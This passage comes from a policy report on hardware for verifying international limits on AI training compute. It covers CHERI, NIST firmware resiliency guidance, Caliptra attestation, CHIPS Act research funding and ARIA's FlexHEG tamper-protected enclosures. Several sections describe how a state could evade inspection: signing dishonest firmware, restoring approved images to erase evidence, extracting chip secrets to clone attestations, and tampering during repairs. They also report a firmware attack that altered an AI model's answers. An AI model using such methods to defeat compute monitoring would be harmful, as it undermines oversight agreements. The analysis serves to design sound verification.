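CHERI does better on **inspectability** than any of the American programs except the work on imaging chips. Cambridge has published the architecture with mathematical models and proofs of its security properties, and Microsoft and lowRISC's small processor core is open source. A Chinese laboratory could check the proofs, read the core's design and have its own copy manufactured. The proofs apply to the architecture, not to manufactured chips, so both sides would still have to strip sample chips to look for hardware Trojans.

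The hardware should be inexpensive. A 32-bit microcontroller needs one tag bit for every 64-bit capability, which adds about 1.6% to its memory, and a small chip with an existing open design would cost little compared with a $30,000 accelerator. Engineers are likely to be the greater expense, because few have experience with CHERI and adapting firmware to it takes more effort than adapting ordinary applications.

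## NIST guidance on roots of trust and firmware

CHERI makes firmware harder to exploit but doesn't stop a chip from running firmware that someone has replaced. NIST, the US standards agency, addresses that problem in Special Publication 800-193, released in final form in May 2018. The guidance is meant to help manufacturers build computers that block unauthorized firmware, detect corrupted firmware and restore a good copy. It has an effect only when other organizations build it into their products. One result is Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design supported by Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia.

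### Protection, detection and recovery

The public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) uses "platform" to mean the hardware and firmware beneath a computer's operating system. NIST's earlier guidelines covered only the firmware that starts the main processor. But a computer may contain tens or hundreds of smaller processors with their own firmware, including in its network card, disks, power supply and fans. Malicious firmware in one of them can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

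The draft sets requirements for three functions, each with its own root of trust:

- **Protection** stops anyone from installing unauthorized firmware. The root of trust for update stores a public key, usually the manufacturer's, and checks the signature on every new firmware image. Forging a signature must take an attacker about 2^112 steps.
- **Detection** catches changes that got past the protection. Before the device runs its stored firmware, the root of trust for detection checks the firmware's signature or hash. An attack that corrupts the firmware must not also disable this check.
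- **Recovery** replaces corrupted firmware. The root of trust for recovery finds an authentic copy, either in protected storage on the device or over the network, and installs it.

Manufacturers usually put these roots of trust in read-only memory or allow only signed changes to them. Read-only memory is safer from attackers, but the manufacturer can't fix a mistake in it later.

The same three functions apply to "critical data", meaning settings a device needs to work securely, such as the list of disks a server may start from. These settings are harder to protect than firmware because administrators have legitimate reasons to change them.

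Simple devices may lack the means to check or repair themselves, so the draft lets them rely on a more capable device in the same computer. A computer counts as "protected" or "recoverable" only if every device it needs to start and operate meets the relevant guidelines. It counts as "resilient" if all of those devices meet every guideline.

### An AI server starts with corrupted firmware

Consider a server with eight accelerators and a separate security chip on its main board. An attacker has changed a few bytes of the firmware stored on one accelerator. If the server follows all the guidelines, it might start as follows:

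1. **Check the main processor.** The security chip starts first and prevents the main processor from running. It checks the processor's firmware, finds it intact and lets the processor start.
2. **Check the accelerators.** Each accelerator runs code from its own read-only memory, which computes a hash of the stored firmware and compares it with the manufacturer's signature. Seven accelerators pass. On the eighth the signature doesn't match, so the accelerator does not run the firmware.
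3. **Report the failure.** The eighth accelerator logs the failure and notifies the server's administrator. The draft recommends both steps but requires neither.
4. **Find a good copy.** The accelerator looks for a backup in its protected storage. If it has none, it requests one from the security chip or over the network. It checks the signature on the copy and also the version number, because an old image can be authentic but contain a known flaw.
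5. **Restore and restart.** The accelerator overwrites the corrupted image with the good copy and starts again. This time the check passes, and the server loads its operating system.

A server that is only "protected" might stop after the third step and wait for a technician. Automatic recovery is faster if an attack corrupts thousands of machines at once, but Regenscheid warns that it can destroy evidence by overwriting the attacker's firmware. He recommends saving a copy of that firmware where practical. The restored firmware may also be the version the attacker exploited, which would let the attacker repeat the attack.

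### Physical presence as permission

SP 800-193 mainly addresses attackers who reach a computer through software. They may have taken over the whole operating system, so the draft tells manufacturers to treat anything the operating system sends to the firmware as untrusted. The guidelines also help against accidents, such as a power failure during an update.

The draft sets much looser rules for people standing next to the machine. It allows a "secure local update", in which someone who proves they are physically present, for example by pressing a button inside the case, can install firmware without the usual signature check. This helps when a server is too damaged to accept an ordinary update, and malware can't use this method if it requires pressing a button. In verification, however, the person at the server works for the owner, whom the inspecting party suspects.

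Regenscheid acknowledges that rogue administrators and others with physical access could abuse this feature. He calls additional physical protection essential but outside the document's scope. In the draft, "immutable" means that a component cannot be changed through the normal update process, but a manufacturer may still be able to alter it with service tools connected directly to the machine.

### Server firmware and AI

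The draft explicitly covers GPUs but describes them mainly as devices that drive a computer's display. In an AI server, GPUs do most of the computing, and the firmware around them can also affect the result.

In October 2026 the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that tampering with server hardware could change an AI model's answers. Scripps News reported that Eclypsium's researchers made a model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to a hospital. The researchers worked remotely on an Nvidia platform but said other companies' hardware could have the same weakness.

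Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block the attack, which works only if certain security settings are off. Eclypsium sells protection against firmware attacks, so it has an interest in publicizing them, but two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. The research suggests that, besides a report about the accelerator's firmware, an inspecting party needs to know about the other devices in the server that can reach the accelerator's memory.

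Attackers have already targeted this layer. Cyber Security News describes a flaw, disclosed in March 2025, that let outsiders bypass the login on a common type of server management controller. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have used, reportedly the first flaw in such a controller to appear there.

Firmware checks can't catch every hardware problem. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing one bit in a GPU's memory. A start-up check would not detect such a change because it leaves the stored firmware intact.

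### Related NIST work

**Testing cryptography.** Federal Information Processing Standard 140-3 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and make signatures. Accredited laboratories test each product, and NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency validate the results. Unlike SP 800-193, the standard covers physical attacks. The lowest of its four levels requires ordinary commercial construction. Higher levels require visible evidence of tampering, then enclosures that detect an intrusion and erase the keys. The highest level also requires protection against fault injection.

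A verification processor could aim for that level, but validation would not guarantee that it is secure. The Intel security module that a graduate student broke in 2020 was also certified. Validation covers only the module, not the accuracy of the operation counts it signs.

A buyer also needs to know that nobody has swapped parts between the factory and the data center. NIST and several technology vendors built a prototype for checking this, described in Special Publication 1800-34. NIST's *Hardware Security* explains that the manufacturer stores information about a computer's components inside the computer. When the computer arrives, the buyer uses software to compare that information with the parts present. Inspectors could use the same procedure to look for undeclared changes to a server. However, the procedure relies on the manufacturer's record and on each component reporting its identity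 correctly, so an altered chip that still reports the right identity would pass.

NIST Internal Report 8517, from 2024, describes 98 ways hardware weaknesses can lead to a security failure. For each one, it explains how an attacker might exploit the weakness, where it usually occurs and what damage could follow. The designers of a verification chip could use the report as a checklist, although a chip that passed could still have weaknesses nobody has thought of.

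In 2015 NIST published a proof of concept for restricting cloud computing to trusted hardware in an approved location, to help cloud customers control where their data goes. An inspector would need a location report that is reliable even if the data center's operator wants to falsify it.

NIST also has a newer hardware security program, separate from its management of research money under the CHIPS Act. As of September 2025, most of it was still planned. One project would measure how well logic locking, split manufacturing and watermarking work, since some of these techniques have no accepted measure of effectiveness. Another would estimate power side-channel leaks while a chip is still a design. Accurate estimates currently require a finished chip and millions of power measurements. NIST also plans a public collection of flawed and corrected chip designs for testing security tools. Two rival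 states could run their own tools on it and compare results without revealing their own chips.

### How guidance becomes a product

SP 800-193 is voluntary for private companies, so its influence depends largely on customers. The final *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) suggests that buyers use it to guide their procurement. A data center operator might, for example, refuse servers that can't recover from corrupted firmware. Suppliers have responded with products they advertise as following the guidelines, such as Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)*, a hardware-based system for protecting server firmware. NIST doesn't certify products against SP 800-193, so claims of conformity usually come from vendors.

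Caliptra applies the NIST guidance inside the processor chip. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source group unconnected with the CHIPS Act, publishes the circuit designs and firmware, which chipmakers can use for free. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists data center CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI accelerators) among the intended chips. The first version of the specification dates from March 2024, almost six years after the final NIST guidelines, and version 2.1 of the circuit design followed in October 2025.

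Two of the largest buyers of data center chips, Microsoft and Google, helped start Caliptra, whereas CHERI had struggled to find a large customer. After the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that both companies would require the technology in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* later reported that Google was adding Caliptra to its own chips and working with suppliers to add it to theirs, including GPUs. Microsoft describes adoption as broad, but its assessment is not independent because it helped start the project.

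Claims that particular AI accelerators conform to SP 800-193 are much harder to find. A plan to put Caliptra in GPUs doesn't show that any GPU on sale meets the guidelines. The H100 already has attestation, but that doesn't show conformity either, because a chip can report its firmware accurately without being able to restore a corrupted image. An inspecting party would need a list of the requirements each model meets, with test results.

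### How Caliptra ties a key to firmware

SP 800-193 describes roots of trust for update, detection and recovery, but the draft sets no requirements for a root of trust for reporting, the function an inspecting party needs most. Caliptra adds this function using DICE, a method that makes a chip's signing key depend on its firmware.

Each chip has a unique secret, *s*₀, which only its start-up code can use. This code computes the hash *h* of the firmware that will run next and derives a new secret:

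*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *h*)

Here *f* is a function that is impractical to reverse. The start-up code makes a signing key from *s*₁ and issues a certificate that links the key to *h*. It then blocks further access to *s*₀ and starts the firmware. Altered firmware has a different *h*, and therefore a different *s*₁ and signing key, so it can't sign with the approved version's key. An inspector who receives a valid signature learns which chip sent the report and which firmware that chip started with.

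Chipmakers also need ways to debug faulty chips, and CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that some debugging modes give an outside operator full access to the chip. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, one of its goals was to confirm that a chip in debugging mode can't present certificates backed by the vendor. Other goals covered side-channel leaks, defenses against fault injection and attempts to leave measurements out of a report.

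### When the owner is the suspect

Under SP 800-193, a firmware update needs both the manufacturer's signature, which shows that the image is authentic, and the owner's permission to install it. How well this works for verification depends on which side controls the manufacturer.

Suppose the United States inspects a Chinese data center full of Nvidia accelerators. The owner writes firmware that reports half the true number of operations, but can't produce Nvidia's signature for it. An accelerator that conforms to the NIST guidance rejects the firmware, so the signature check, an ordinary security feature, helps the United States.

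Suppose China inspects an American data center with the same accelerators. The American government could order Nvidia to sign the dishonest firmware, and every accelerator would accept it as authentic. Attestation would still report the new firmware's hash, but this would help Chinese inspectors only if they knew which firmware to expect and had examined it themselves.

Recovery can also work against inspectors. An owner that ran dishonest firmware for a 29-day training run could then restore the approved version. The next start-up check would pass, and the recovery might have erased the evidence. The draft recommends a log but leaves it under the administrator's control. Inspectors would need a record that the owner can't reset, such as a counter that goes up by one at every start. If it read 41 at the last inspection and the owner has declared one restart, a reading of 44 would mean there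 were two undeclared restarts.

Physical access is the hardest problem. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the attestation of widely used commercial processors. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (2026) describes how a researcher with physical access changed factory-locked settings on a type of Nvidia chip also used in data centers. Neither result shows that every accelerator is vulnerable, but a state could spend far more than these researchers did.

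An owner that extracted the secret *s*₀ from a Caliptra chip could calculate the signing key for the approved firmware and imitate the chip on any computer. An attestation therefore proves little about a chip that its owner could have opened or manipulated since the last inspection. Seals, enclosures and inspections would have to show that the owner hadn't done this. Each chip has a different secret, so the owner would have to repeat the extraction for each of the roughly 8,000 accelerators that together could finish a run at the cap in a year.

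### A standard for verification

A verification standard could keep much of SP 800-193, including its signature checks and the rule that corrupted firmware must not run. It would have to change the threat model so that the owner's presence no longer counts as permission for a local update. Local updates might instead require an inspector on site or a signature from the inspecting party.

Both sides could also sign ordinary updates. The root of trust for update would hold a public key from each side and accept a firmware image only if both had signed it. Neither government could then install dishonest firmware alone, even if it controlled the manufacturer. However, either could block an urgent security fix, and a 30-day review would leave the owner's servers exposed to a known flaw in the meantime. An emergency procedure would shorten the delay but give the owner a way to avoid scrutiny.

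The parties would need shared reference values for the approved firmware before signing anything. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises a database of 15 million known-good images, but one company's private collection would not satisfy two rival states. The states could instead review the source code together, compile it separately and check that the hashes match.

The work of reviewing firmware depends on the number of different images rather than the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight per server has 12,500 servers. If each server contains 100 devices with firmware, the cluster has 1.25 million such devices. But if the servers are identical, there are at most 100 different images. With four updates a year for each, reviewers would have to examine 400 images a year, or about eight a week. A government could manage that, provided the vendors hand over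 their source code. Using servers with fewer devices that can affect the accelerator would reduce the work.

The standard should also specify how hard evaluators must try to break a product. They might receive 100 accelerators, worth $3 million, and a year in a well-equipped laboratory, since a cheating state could give its own engineers at least as much. Tests by a third country or a joint team would make it harder for either side to hide the flaws it found, but those evaluators would learn how to defeat the mechanism.

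NIST has experience with this kind of document, and some proposals would have it lead American research on verification. NIST's authorship could be a drawback abroad, however. Regenscheid's draft thanks National Security Agency staff for "substantial contributions", which would reassure an American agency but probably not a Chinese one. An international standards body would be a better place to agree on the final text. FIPS 140-3 already adopts an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so laboratories in different countries can test products against the same requirements.

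### NIST's work and the five requirements

NIST's guidance helps most with making a chip's reports trustworthy. Signature checks and measured boot make it much harder to replace approved firmware through software, and Caliptra can report which firmware a chip started with. These mechanisms don't count training operations or show that the approved firmware is itself trustworthy.

Caliptra meets the identity requirement against remote attackers because it gives each chip its own secret and a way to prove it holds that secret. SP 800-193 alone doesn't require this. An owner who extracts the secret can still clone the chip's identity.

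SP 800-193 does not meet the requirement for protection against an owner with physical access, which it leaves to other measures. The higher levels of FIPS 140-3 would give a small verification processor some protection, but they were not written for an accelerator that draws hundreds of watts. Passing at the highest level also doesn't prove that a chip can resist an attack by a state.

Caliptra is easier to inspect than most commercial hardware. Anyone can read its circuit designs and firmware, as well as the NIST documents, and outside reviewers have examined the design. But the rest of the accelerator and most server firmware remain proprietary, and both sides would still have to check that the manufactured chips match the published design.

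The cost should be low. Caliptra is free to use and occupies a small part of a large chip. Even at $20 each, separate security chips for all 12,500 servers in the example would cost $250,000, compared with $3 billion for the accelerators. Reviewing firmware and testing against physical attacks would cost more, but those costs depend mainly on the number of designs and updates, so adding more identical accelerators would increase them little.

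## Security in the CHIPS Act research institutions

Besides writing security guidance, NIST manages one of the largest public funds for chip research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent agency, $11 billion for research and $39 billion for factories. Some of the research money went to hardware security. In 2025 the department began canceling most of the research awards, and it now asks companies for shares in return for funding.

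### Four programs and a separate defense fund

According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, the law provides for four research programs:

- The **National Semiconductor Technology Center** was to be a consortium in which companies, universities and the government would do advanced research and make prototype chips. Commerce paid a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it.
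- The **National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program** supports better ways of joining several pieces of silicon in one package, as the H100 does with its processor and memory.
- NIST's **metrology program** develops measurement methods and standards for chipmaking.
- **Manufacturing USA institutes** bring companies and universities together to improve production. Commerce funded one for chips, called SMART USA.

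An early plan from Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, set aside more than $5 billion for the center, more than $3 billion for packaging, $285 million for the institute, $130 million for metrology projects and $54 million for small businesses, according to MeriTalk. By January 2025 Commerce had awarded Natcast $7.4 billion, or 67% of the whole fund, while the packaging program had made three awards of $100 million each.

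The Department of Defense received another $2 billion, according to EMSNow's *Tracking the Progress of the CHIPS R&D Programs*. Part of it pays for the Microelectronics Commons, a network of regional hubs that help turn laboratory designs into prototypes.

### Looking for the security share

The law lists "metrology for security and supply chain verification" among the center's four technical priorities. Verification here means confirming a chip's origin and condition, not a state's compliance with an agreement. GAO's account of Natcast's work describes three planned facilities and a training center, none dedicated to hardware security.

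Security is easier to find in the metrology program. In 2022 NIST set out seven "grand challenges" after workshops with more than 800 participants. The seventh concerns the security of chips and their provenance, the record of where a chip and its parts came from. NIST was worried about counterfeits, hardware Trojans, and malware in chiplets, the small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine in a package. The contributors it thanks include Serge Leef, who had by then moved from DARPA to Microsoft.

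NIST's *Metrology Gaps in the Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2023) divides the challenges into 32 lines of work. The four under security are design methods that address a stated threat model, better testing and tracking over a chip's life, written standards for hardware security and provenance, and trustworthy use of AI in chip production. NIST then chose ten priority areas, including supply chain trust and assurance.

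By December 2025 NIST had spent $347.3 million on 65 projects in its own laboratories. GAO doesn't break this sum down by topic. An equal split among the priority areas would give supply chain trust about $35 million, or 0.3% of the $11 billion, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. NIST's web page for projects on security and provenance, *Grand Challenge 7*, listed none in August 2026, though perhaps only because nobody had tagged the relevant projects.

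Some projects with other main purposes could also help inspectors. GAO mentions one that makes 3D images of features beneath a chip's surface, for both manufacturing and security. EDFA (2025), a magazine on chip failure analysis, lists 3D X-ray imaging and a microscope that times the faint light that transistors emit as they switch. A laboratory might be able to use such tools to check parts of an accelerator without destroying it.

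NIST also gave 17 small businesses a total of $4.8 million, less than a tenth of the sum in Locascio's plan. One award, listed on HigherGov, pays the Provenance Chain Network in Oregon to develop a digital credential system for chips and their parts. An inspector could use a credential to learn who made an accelerator, but the credential would stay valid even if the owner later altered the chip.

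The three packaging awards were for glass substrates, silicon substrates and a method of packaging many chips together on a carrier wafer. A substrate is the base layer that holds and connects the chips. GAO mentions no security aim for any of the awards. NIST's hardware security program has more relevant plans, which include using electron beams to check the wiring of interposers, the thin layers that connect chips inside a package. An attacker who changed this wiring could intercept a signal between two chips without altering either one.

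SMART USA worked on digital twins, which are virtual copies of production lines, updated with live data. In principle, such detailed records could also show that a factory had run an undeclared batch of accelerators. But Semiconductor Research Corporation, the nonprofit that ran the institute, promoted digital twins as a way to cut costs, shorten production and reduce defects.

One of the Microelectronics Commons' technical areas is secure computing for small connected devices. Its published totals, like those of the Commerce programs, don't separate security from other work, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share of either fund went to security.

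The largest clearly labeled security item was the Secure Enclave, a supply of advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Congress told Commerce to set aside $3.5 billion for it from the money for factories, ten times what NIST had spent on all 65 metrology projects. A Chinese party would be unlikely to trust these chips for verification, a drawback they share with chips from the Trusted Foundry Program.

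### A shared record of where chips come from

The work closest to a register of accelerators is a NIST effort on traceability, the ability to follow a chip from design to disposal. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) describes two workshops. At the first, in April 2025, chip companies ranked traceability as their top goal. NIST then invited large buyers to a second workshop in January 2026, where Google, Microsoft and IBM gave presentations. The slides list AMD and Intel among the participants, but not Nvidia.

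Participants agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one. They were willing to agree on standards and shared terms but reluctant to reveal proprietary data, and they did not agree on who should pay.

The cloud companies and chipmakers planned to agree within six months on the minimum information to record about each chip, and to have a trial system six months after that, which would also show what tracking costs. NIST planned to begin its own prototype in mid-2026 and would probably hold a workshop on it in spring 2027. Several companies have asked the CHIPS research office to fund such work.

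An inspecting party could use these records to estimate how many accelerators a factory had made and who first bought them. It could then ask the buyers to account for their chips. But the records come from the companies, and a state could order its own factory to leave a batch out of them. Companies that won't show their data to one another are also unlikely to show it to a rival government.

### The break with Natcast

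Natcast signed its main funding agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration. The money was to last until 2034, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser*.

Soon afterwards, NIST dismissed two-thirds of the people who oversaw the research programs, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, a policy proposal that urged the government to rehire them. For *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Zhang (2025) spoke to five anonymous sources who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it for the government. One said almost everyone at Commerce who supervised the center left during the year. Another said the department's new leaders had withheld approvals, which stopped Natcast from making new research awards. The department did not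 respond to Zhang.

On August 25, Lutnick (2025), the Secretary of Commerce, told Natcast that it had been "established in violation of federal law" and that the agreement was therefore void. The law bars an agency from creating a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress has specifically authorized it. The Justice Department had earlier advised that Natcast was legal, but now found errors in that reasoning. In a letter to its members, Natcast (2025) pointed out that Congress had authorized the center as a public-private consortium, but the dispute was about whether Commerce could create a separate company to run the center.

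Natcast laid off its employees and closed in September. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for leases and other costs. The three research facilities lost their funding. One of them, in Albany, New York, was to receive $825 million for work on the most advanced lithography. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost in the change of approach.

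In November 2025 NIST also closed an expert group that shared metrology data, and in December Commerce ended SMART USA's award because it didn't fit the administration's priorities. The industry committee that advised on all four programs lapsed. Altogether, Commerce canceled awards worth $7.8 billion, 71% of the research fund.

### From research grants to shareholdings

Commerce replaced the separate competitions with a single call for proposals, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025). It accepts applications until September 2029 for projects that need at least $10 million and last up to five years. Its topics include supply chain verification and standards for provenance and security. Applicants may have to give the government shares, patent licenses or part of their revenue. In April 2026 Commerce amended the call so that it could also invest in companies without tying the money to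 a research project.

By mid-July 2026 Commerce had made three awards under the new approach, all in exchange for equity:

- $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chipmaking materials
- $250 million to I-Pulse, for chips that work in harsh environments
- $150 million to xLight, for a new light source for lithography

According to NIST (2026), the government's minority stake in SandboxAQ gives it no control over the company. The Department of Commerce (2026) describes the award as a way to reduce dependence on foreign-controlled materials. Commerce also announced nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion in total, almost six times what NIST had spent on its internal metrology projects. None of these awards lists hardware security as a purpose.

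Two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected the department to pay for product development at private companies instead of risky long-term research. The awards so far partly support their prediction, although a new light source for lithography is a risky investment.

### What still operated in mid-2026

Official web pages are not always a reliable guide. In March 2026 NIST still described SMART USA as an active institute, a month after it had closed. GAO's account, current to July 15, 2026, gives this picture of the Commerce programs:

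| Program | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | $7.4 billion award canceled | Commerce issued a new charter in April 2026 and plans to run the center itself |
| Advanced packaging | Three awards of $100 million | One terminated, two undecided |
| NIST metrology projects | $347.3 million spent | 64 of 65 continue |
| Small-business metrology awards | $4.8 million | Continuing, with no decision on a second round |
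| SMART USA | $285 million award canceled | Closed in February 2026 |

The new charter lists the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Science Foundation as members of the center. In May 2026 Commerce officials said they had not yet discussed it with any of the three. GAO recommended that Commerce produce detailed plans for the center, the packaging program and the advisory committee within a year, and Commerce agreed. GAO's review did not cover the Microelectronics Commons, which belongs to the Department of Defense.

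### Packages and test chips for verification

Packaging research could help protect the connection between an AI accelerator and a separate verification chip. A small verification chip with a public design is practical to inspect, but if it sits elsewhere on the circuit board, the owner can reach the wires between the two. Advanced packaging could put both chips under one lid, so the owner would have to open the package to tamper with the connection. Opening it might ruin a $30,000 accelerator and would probably leave marks.

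The package could also contain a fine mesh of wires that serves as a PUF, like the enclosure O'Gara and colleagues describe. Researchers would first have to show that the key derived from the mesh stays the same as a 700-watt accelerator heats up and cools down thousands of times. The three packaging awards were not intended to test this, but the companies that received them work with suitable materials and equipment.

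A prototype line could make enough verification chips for a full trial in one batch. At 10 square millimeters each, more than 6,000 chips would fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, so a typical batch of 25 wafers would yield over 150,000 before defects. That is enough to equip a cluster of 100,000 AI chips and leave thousands for each side to take apart.

The Albany site would have been of little use for making verification chips, which can use an old manufacturing process. The planned Arizona facility would have been much more suitable because it was to combine prototype manufacturing with packaging. Without it, researchers can still order the chips from a commercial factory, but they may find it harder to persuade a packaging company to interrupt accelerator production for an experiment.

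### A base for verification research?

One think-tank proposal would fund verification research through these bodies, and the law already permits much of that work. If all the preliminary awards go ahead, including another $874 million that Commerce announced in late July, about $6.7 billion of the research fund would remain. A $100 million program on tamper-evident packages and verification chips would use 1.5% of that remainder. The smallest project the call accepts is $10 million, more than twice the $4.1 million in FlexHEG grants recorded for 2024.

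NIST can also bring together chipmakers and cloud companies, which between them make and own a large share of the world's accelerators. A private foundation would struggle to do the same.

The new funding terms are a serious obstacle, however. A verification chip will make money only if a government requires it, so an applicant has little to offer in return for an award. Former officials also told Zhang that Lutnick wanted results before the administration ends in January 2029. On-chip metering might take eight years by the longer of Ansari's estimates, which would have fitted within Natcast's original schedule but is too long for Lutnick's.

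Commerce also owns a stake in Intel, which it obtained through the factory program and which was worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026. If Commerce evaluated Intel hardware for an international agreement, Chinese officials would be unlikely to regard it as neutral, because Intel's share price affects Commerce's own finances.

Chinese engineers couldn't take part in the research. Only American organizations can apply, and NIST bars "foreign entities of concern", which include the Chinese state, from collaborating even without pay. This is a normal precaution in a program meant to strengthen American industry, and NIST could still publish the finished designs. But Chinese engineers would then review a mechanism they had no part in choosing, and they might prefer to start again.

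The cancellations may have done more lasting damage than the rules. Natcast's main agreement lasted seven months. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years on the center before it disappeared, and that "a lot of people are just going to decide not to engage" with its replacement. A chipmaker that redesigned a package for a verification program would be taking a similar risk, because the next secretary could cancel the program.

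NIST's internal projects are the exception. As of May 2026, one had finished and the rest were still running. NIST's laboratories are therefore the most sensible place for verification research among the CHIPS institutions. They could work on imaging, test methods and standards, where they already have staff and equipment. Designing and producing verification chips would need a more stable sponsor.

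### The CHIPS programs and the five requirements

The programs contribute most by making hardware easier to inspect. Better X-ray imaging and ways to check the wiring inside a chip package would help each side examine hardware for itself. Excluding Chinese participants limits this benefit, because China would have to reproduce the tools before it could trust them.

Traceability would give inspectors a record of each chip's origin, which would help them find undeclared accelerators. It doesn't fully meet the identity requirement, because inspectors can't use a record to prove that the chip in a rack is the one it describes. To prove that, they would still need the chip to hold a key that the owner can't extract.

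Packaging research could improve protection against an owner with physical access, but it has not done so yet. None of the three awards had a stated security aim, and Commerce has terminated one and left the future of the other two uncertain.

The programs offer almost nothing to support honest reporting. They measure how well factories make chips, and no published project measures what a chip computes after it is sold.

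Shared prototype lines could have made it cheaper to develop a verification chip, but the Commerce Department canceled them before they opened. The cost of tracking chips is still unknown, and the companies' trial system is supposed to provide the first estimate.

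## ARIA and its commissioned work on AI chips

The American programs aimed to protect chips for the people who buy and own them. The three reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned in 2025 instead address how rival states could check each other's AI chips. They describe a design for FlexHEG, the tamper-protected processor that would sit beside an accelerator. ARIA does not appear to have started a program to build it.

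### How program directors choose

The British government announced ARIA in February 2021 and backed it with £800 million for high-risk research, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. The agency starts from a broad field, which it calls an opportunity space. According to ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, such a field should be important if true, neglected relative to its potential, and ready for new people or money to make a difference.

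A program director then drafts a narrower program and publishes the draft for criticism. One of these drafts, ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, says that a program should change people's view of what is possible or valuable, promise very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. There is a strong case that verification hardware meets the last test, since no buyer of accelerators is asking for it.

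According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), the director also chooses the projects, after experts inside and outside the agency have assessed each proposal, and has to justify the choices internally. ARIA expects a good proposal to be excellent on some criteria and weak on others, and it judges the portfolio as a whole. A single director who wanted to build verification hardware could therefore make a lot of progress, but even a strong proposal will not be funded if no director takes an interest.

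### Three reports and an unpublished price

Three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees name ARIA as the body that commissioned them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the politics. Their introductions don't give the price or terms of the commissions. The engineering report puts the cost of developing the hardware at $10–100 million.

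David Dalrymple, a co-author of the overview, developed the original concept. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* now lists another co-author, Nora Ammann, as a program director, so the idea has at least one supporter inside the agency.

Dalrymple first imagined a chip that enforced agreed rules by itself. It would never report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't determine its user's intentions from a computation, because the same computation finds a software flaw whether the user wants to repair or exploit it. The scheme would also need tamper protection and rule-checking so reliable that nobody had to inspect the chips, which is implausible for a new technology. Inspectors would need a register of chips and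 their owners, which would remove much of the promised privacy.

The reports therefore give equal weight to a less ambitious use, in which the owner sends the inspecting party a short signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The hardware confirms the statement without revealing anything else about the model. Enforcement, in which the hardware blocks forbidden work, becomes optional.

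### A sealed box that has to lose heat

FlexHEG combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and signs statements about its use, with a secure enclosure around the processor and accelerator to prevent the owner from physically tampering with them.

The enclosure's required strength depends on whether the promise concerns past or future use. Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, because inspectors only need to notice if someone has opened a large number of units. A promise about future use is harder to secure because a state might break it openly. The enclosure would then have to disable the accelerator before the owner could bypass the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a destructive surge through the chip, thousands of one-time electrical switches spread across the silicon, and a thin reactive layer that burns the chip's surface.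 They consider the capacitors suitable for existing accelerators, whereas the switches have to be designed into the chip.

A fine conductive mesh in the walls could detect a break-in. Sensors measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If the mesh instead serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF), it needs no battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. A PUF is also a weak way to disable a chip. If its key unlocks firmware that the accelerator needs to run, an owner who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could load it onto every chip it had broken open.

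The enclosure is much harder to design than one for a small security device because it must release far more heat, up to 1,200 watts from an Nvidia B200 accelerator. Air cooling requires openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. They also suggest using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure could pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

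Repairs are also a problem, because ideally nobody would open the enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 a day. Many would need only a restart, but if one in ten required a new part, technicians would open about five enclosures a day, and someone could use any of those repairs to hide tampering.

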